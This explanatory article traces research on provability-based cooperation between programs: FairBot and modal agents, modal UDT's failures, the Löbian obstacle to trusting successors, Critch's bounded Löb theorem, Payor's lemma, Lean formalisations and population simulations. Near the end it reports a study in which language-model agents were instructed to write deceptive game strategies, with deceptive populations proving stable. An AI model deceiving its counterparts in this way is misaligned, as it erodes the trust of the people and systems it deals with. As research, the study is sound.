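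The Newcomb problem falls outside these results because the predictor responds to what PA can prove about the agent. LaVictoire, who worked out the example with Herreshoff, had shown by March 2015 that no modal agent can do best on all problems like this. In their example, one problem rewards the agent if PA proves that it takes action *a*, and another rewards it if PA proves that it doesn't. At world 0 every boxed sentence is true, so a modal agent makes the same move in both problems. If that move is *a*, PA cannot prove that the agent avoids *a* in the second problem, and if it is anything else, PA cannot prove that the agent takes *a* in the first.

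LaVictoire also conjectured that matters would improve if modal UDT moved to a stronger system after each failed search and the predictor used a system stronger than all of them. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives counterexamples. In one, an agent that always takes the same action does better than modal UDT.

Fallenstein found a subtler failure in early 2015. In this problem, action 2 always gives a middling outcome, while action 1 gives the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it gives the worst. If modal UDT uses PA and considers action 1 first, it takes action 1 at world 0, where every sentence counts as provable, and gets the worst outcome. It then settles on action 2. Action 1 would have given it the best outcome, but the agent's only evidence about action 1 comes from a world where arithmetic is inconsistent.

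This seems more damaging than the evil problems, which give a particular agent a low payoff whatever it does. *Third-person counterfactuals* explains the difference. The optimality result compares an agent with other agents, not with how the same agent would have done if it had acted differently.

### Other games

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends modal agents to any game with finitely many players and moves. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. If players submit modal agents, this game has no equilibrium. Every modal agent's move eventually settles, so for any finite list of opponents, some modal agent beats them all. At each world it plays the move that would have beaten its opponent at the world below, and it stops adjusting once all the opponents on the list have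 settled. Choosing an agent at random doesn't help much, because almost all the probability must fall on some finite list of agents, which a single opponent can beat. Equilibria do exist if the agents themselves can randomise their moves.

Players whose agents read each other's code can also share the gains from exploitation. Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma pays 10 for defecting on a cooperator, 0 for being defected on, 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Two PrudentBots get 2 each. Players who independently cooperate with the same probability can average at most about 3.3. If each player instead submits a modal agent drawn at random from a suitable collection, one agent always exploits the other and each player has an even chance of getting the 10, for an average of 5. This average is possible in equilibrium, but only if the players draw from infinitely many agents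 of ever higher rank.

Modal agents don't remove conflicts between coalitions. Even if three pirates submit modal agents to divide ten coins by majority agreement, two of them can always gain by cutting out the third.

### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein also worked on a problem that Löb's theorem creates for an agent that wants to build a successor. Suppose the agent takes an action only if PA proves the action is good, and the successor will follow the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves good really is good. That means proving □G → G for each action, where G is the sentence "this action is good". By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves G. The agent would therefore have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. It could trust a successor that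 used a suitably weaker system, but then each generation would have to use a weaker system than the last.

LaVictoire explained this obstacle, along with modal combat and modal UDT, in lecture notes called *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. The notes began as a workshop talk, and MIRI released them in March 2015. When a reader suggested that the agent could assume its own reasoning to be consistent, LaVictoire replied that a formal system that assumes its own consistency is inconsistent. In March he also announced MIRI's research forum to LessWrong readers and posted a guide to its work on UDT.

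Fallenstein and Soares wrote MIRI's technical research agenda. Their paper *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* compares proof search with an approach based on graphical models. Both are attempts to work out what would have happened if a deterministic agent had done something that it logically could not do.

### Was this a useful model of real systems?

Readers of LaVictoire's notes asked why anyone should expect an AI system to reason by deduction, when nothing in AI or cognitive science suggested that it would. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* later argued that a purely formal logic is a poor model of how an agent reasons about a world it is part of, and that a better model removes the obstacle. Another critic objected that MIRI had invented this kind of decision theory and nobody else studied it, so it was no surprise that new theorems came easily.

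LaVictoire agreed that the setting was artificial. He compared the work to looking under a streetlight before going further into the dark. Researchers can prove theorems about deterministic agents in formal systems, and he hoped that many of the results would survive randomness and limited computing power, pointing to versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. MIRI also had practical aims for its work on self-trust. In a reply to reviews published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, it said that writing these ideas in code exposes problems that theory misses. It also wanted to encourage work on theorem provers that could handle such reasoning, though progress had been slow.

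LaVictoire's defence works better for cooperation than for decision theory. Andrew Critch later proved that FairBots with limited proof searches also cooperate. But modal UDT fails on the Newcomb problem even with unlimited computing power, so a lack of realism isn't its only flaw.

### The turn to logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. An agent that uses it can weigh the likely consequences of an action without proving them. Logical induction did not solve the old problems, and *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* starts from two obstacles that Garrabrant had described. The first is how to reason sensibly about actions the agent doesn't take, which had also caused problems for modal UDT. The second is how to choose a policy without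 letting logical facts learned later distort the choice.

The search for an optimal modal agent ended without a theorem that settled the question. *Modal combat*, an article on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment, still listed a good definition of optimality as an open question. An unsigned comment below the article concluded that "the evidence points away from there being any deeply useful form of optimality". The commenter had moved to logical inductors because they allow more than provability logic does, and now saw modal combat as a way to illustrate a few basic ideas rather than an essential part of MIRI's research. A reply to the work on other games likewise called modal combat "increasingly deprecated".

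MIRI later stopped publishing most of its research by default because it feared speeding up progress towards superintelligence, as an employee explained in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. It has since shifted from technical alignment research towards public advocacy.

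## 2016 to 2026: limited proof searches and machine-checked results

FairBot and the other modal agents of 2014 cannot run on a computer, because they rely on an imaginary oracle to know when PA has no proof of a sentence. The 2014 paper said that real programs would get the same results with a large enough limit on proof length.

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch, who worked at MIRI, proved this for FairBot and a wider class of similar programs. Christiano's belief that such a result should exist had encouraged him to look for it. The Journal of Symbolic Logic published the work in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*.

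### FairBot with a proof limit

FairBotₖ searches all proofs of at most k symbols. It cooperates if one of them proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects. The search always ends, but it is far too long in practice. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50ᵏ texts of length k to check.

Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBotₖ does against itself, and at first none gave the correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected each program's search to depend on the other's until both searches ran out. Some correctly answered "cooperate", but for invalid reasons, such as that both players would be better off. The ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't settle the question, because the proof it guarantees might have more than k symbols.

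Critch's version applies to a statement p(k) about a number k, and □ₖ means "has a proof of at most k symbols".

By bounded Löb's theorem, if a proof system proves "for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)", then there is a threshold K such that it proves "for every k greater than K, p(k)".

The theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can describe every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
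- Its proofs can introduce abbreviations, so that a long expression needs writing out only once.
- If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, the system can verify this in a second proof that isn't too much longer. Critch expected the second proof's length to be roughly proportional to n in real theorem provers, but he did not prove this for a particular system.

The proof follows the one for Löb's theorem while keeping track of proof lengths. It uses two smaller limits, s and m, which grow with k, such as s = √k and m = k^(3/4). The diagonal lemma gives a statement ψ(k) that refers to its own short proofs. The system can prove that each line below holds for every large enough k.

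1. ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → p(k)), by the choice of ψ.
2. □ₛψ(k) → □ₘ□ₛψ(k), because m symbols are enough to verify a proof of s symbols.
3. □ₛψ(k) → □ₖp(k), by combining the proofs from lines 1 and 2. Their total length is about s + m + log k, which is less than k.
4. □ₛψ(k) → p(k), by line 3 and the theorem's assumption about p.
5. ψ(k), by lines 1 and 4.
6. □ₛψ(k), because lines 1 to 5 form a single proof that covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so the result fits within s.
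7. p(k), by lines 4 and 6.

The theorem covers a whole family of statements because of line 6. The general proof has the same length for every k, so it fits within the limit once k is large enough.

Let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. The system can prove this implication for every k, so by the theorem, FairBotₖ cooperates with itself whenever k is above the threshold.

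Critch's second theorem covers pairs of programs with different code and different proof search limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and its search limit must include an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate if both their limits are large enough.

Critch saw a problem here for causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Neither move can affect the other, so defecting is the better choice under causal decision theory. But no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it, so no program can earn the three points for doing so.

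Neither theorem specifies how large k must be. In September 2026, Levine listed finding an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBotₖ as an open problem, saying that with explicit bounds on proof length, the argument would show how long a proof search is enough, not only that some length is. Someone would first have to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires and use it in a repaired version of the cooperation argument. Internal domination presumably means that the system itself must prove the comparisons between lengths, such as the one in line 3. Levine suggested starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, and recording the smallest k at which the programs cooperate.

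### Payor's lemma

A later result, which Critch calls Payor's lemma, gives a shorter route to cooperation when proofs have no length limit.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □x → x, by line 2 and the assumption.
4. PA ⊢ □(□x → x), because line 3 has a proof.
5. PA ⊢ x, by line 4 and the assumption.

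Let x be "both programs cooperate", and suppose each program cooperates exactly when PA proves □x → x. Then □(□x → x) → x follows from the definitions, and the lemma gives x. The same argument works for any number of programs.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one needs no self-referential sentence L and doesn't use the fact that □φ → □□φ. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post on LessWrong, compares the Löbian proof of cooperation with the new one by how many levels of possible worlds are needed to rule out defection. The author needed four levels for the Löbian proof and two for the new one. The two levels correspond roughly to "I imagine you imagining me".

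The post uses a FairBot that cooperates if PA proves "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This turned out to be equivalent to the original FairBot. If PA proves that sentence, the program cooperates, and PA can verify this. PA therefore proves that the program provably cooperates, and so proves that the opponent cooperates, which is the original FairBot's condition for cooperating. The author conceded this in the title of a follow-up post in July 2026. The author also sketched a PrudentBot that would not need to consult DefectBot, but found that it apparently couldn't cooperate with FairBot, because it would have to prove that FairBot defects in a hypothetical case, which again requires PA's consistency.

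### Simulation instead of proof

Programs that simulate each other can also avoid running forever. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain. If ε is 1/20, the chain contains 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates outright, and each earlier program copies the move of the one after it, so both players always cooperate.

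DefectBot can exploit the program with probability ε. A player who defects against the program earns 3ε on average, compared with 2 for cooperating, so cooperation remains the best reply as long as ε is at most ⅔. A smaller ε reduces the losses but makes the simulations longer.

In 2022 Oesterheld asked whether the ε-grounded FairBot would cooperate with programs that use proofs. Let E be the statement "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves E, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, whether it copies FairBot's move or cooperates outright. PA can prove both steps, so it proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it also proves E.

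The original PrudentBot would reject the ε-grounded FairBot because the latter sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changed PrudentBot to require only that its opponent defect against DefectBot with at least a given probability. If that probability is no higher than 1 − ε, the modified PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other.

Two players can thus choose different methods without consulting each other and still cooperate, whereas CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs. Simulation doesn't avoid the computation that proof search requires, though, because a program that simulates FairBotₖ must run FairBotₖ's entire search.

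### Machine-checked proofs

In 2026 researchers began checking these results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that A. M. Berns formalised the modal agents of the 2014 paper, with no limit on proof length.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, formalised programs with limited proof searches. It covers nine programs, which make 45 pairings, including each program against itself. The researchers first proved the outcomes by hand, then built a system of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a Lean proof. The system re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes without help.

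In November, Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. They designed the definitions and theorem statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove a version of Critch's fourth assumption for a specific proof system. The length of the second proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the first. This bound is much weaker than Critch expected but is enough for his theorem. The threshold for k remains unknown.

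The formalisation also corrected an error in a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. They described a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and said that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. It actually defects against every opponent once k is large enough. If the program can prove that it defects, it can prove that the "if" part is false, which proves the whole sentence and makes it defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore defects. Modal UDT had trouble with the same kind of spurious if-then sentence.

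### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch later renamed FairBotₖ "DupocBot", short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. The 2022 paper listed the outcome of a match between the two as an open problem.

Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a symmetry argument. Their proof system represents the two actions by the numbers 0 and 1 but doesn't specify which is which, so if you swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof, you get another valid proof of the same length.

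1. Swap the two actions in both programs. Each proof search succeeds or fails as before, so each player's move is reversed.
2. The swap also turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. This is the original match with the players in each other's seats.
3. CupodBot's move must therefore be the opposite of DupocBot's, so one cooperates and the other defects.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

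The result holds for every k. Neither program finds the proof it is looking for, so both fall back on their default moves.

### Outcomes that depend on an open question

The nine unsettled pairings all depend on whether one program can prove, within its limit, that another program's search fails. In one, FairBotₖ plays CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everything except CupodBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, finds none and cooperates. FairBotₖ should then cooperate too, but it needs a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search of all proofs of up to k symbols fails.

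Such a proof would also show that the system cannot prove a contradiction in up to about k symbols, since a contradiction would let it prove anything. The system can prove this for any particular k by checking every case, but nobody knows whether it can do so in only about k symbols. If it can't, FairBotₖ defects against CupodTrollBot. If FairBotₖ finds the proof it needs, both programs cooperate.

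PrudentBot had the same difficulty without length limits, which is why it uses PA+1 for its DefectBot test. When proofs have a limit, the length of a consistency proof matters too. Duclaux and colleagues defined a PrudentBotₖ that uses the limit k for both tests. It cooperates with itself and with FairBotₖ if the proofs it needs are short enough, and otherwise defects against both. PrudentBot, the best-known improvement on FairBot, may therefore lose its main advantages when both tests have the same limit.

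### Do cooperative programs survive in a population?

A reader of the 2013 preprint had warned that CooperateBots could drift into a population of FairBots and leave it vulnerable to new DefectBots. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs. Four were CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBotₖ and CupodBot, and the other four simulate their opponents against test programs. One of those four, TitForTatBot, copies whatever its opponent does against CooperateBot.

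The simulation used the same payoffs as the table at the start. Programs met at random, and a program's share of the population grew whenever it scored above average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, FairBotₖ and TitForTatBot survived together. FairBotₖ survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%.

The outcomes of two pairings among these programs are unsettled. In the main simulation, the proofs these pairings require were assumed to be too long. When they were instead assumed to be short enough, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

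The simulation leaves out both processes behind the 2013 objection, so these results don't refute it. Shares change only when scores differ, so programs with equal scores cannot drift. Every program is present from the start, and no new DefectBots arrive after the original ones die out. In a fully cooperative population, every program earns 2, but a new DefectBot would earn 3 from each CooperateBot and nothing from FairBotₖ or TitForTatBot. DefectBots can therefore spread if CooperateBots make up more than two-thirds of the population. The simulation shows that cooperation can emerge from a mixed population, but testing whether it lasts would require random drift and new arrivals.

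### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied how language models read and write programs for these games. They first gave models the code of 239 existing programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% of the time when they replaced nearly every meaningful name in the code with a random one.

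In the main experiment, two agents using the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played each other over ten matches of ten rounds each. The agents rewrote their programs for each match. They could study the opponent's previous program and the results so far, and their new programs could read the opponent's current code while running. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and others to use deception where it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid.

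The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple rules based on earlier rounds, similar to tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. But the agents still responded to each other's code when they rewrote their programs. Another model, acting as a judge, classed only 9.9% of the later strategies as independent of the opponent's previous program.

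The researchers then used the average scores to simulate competition between the three types of agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their scores took over.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The two players' programs didn't have to match exactly, and the model wrote them without coordination between the players. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

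None of this tests Löbian cooperation. The programs relied on the history of play and on ordinary code analysis, such as searching for keywords, and the researchers used no formal verification. Because the matches had several rounds, programs could also reward and punish each other without reading any code, which is impossible in the one-shot game that FairBot plays.
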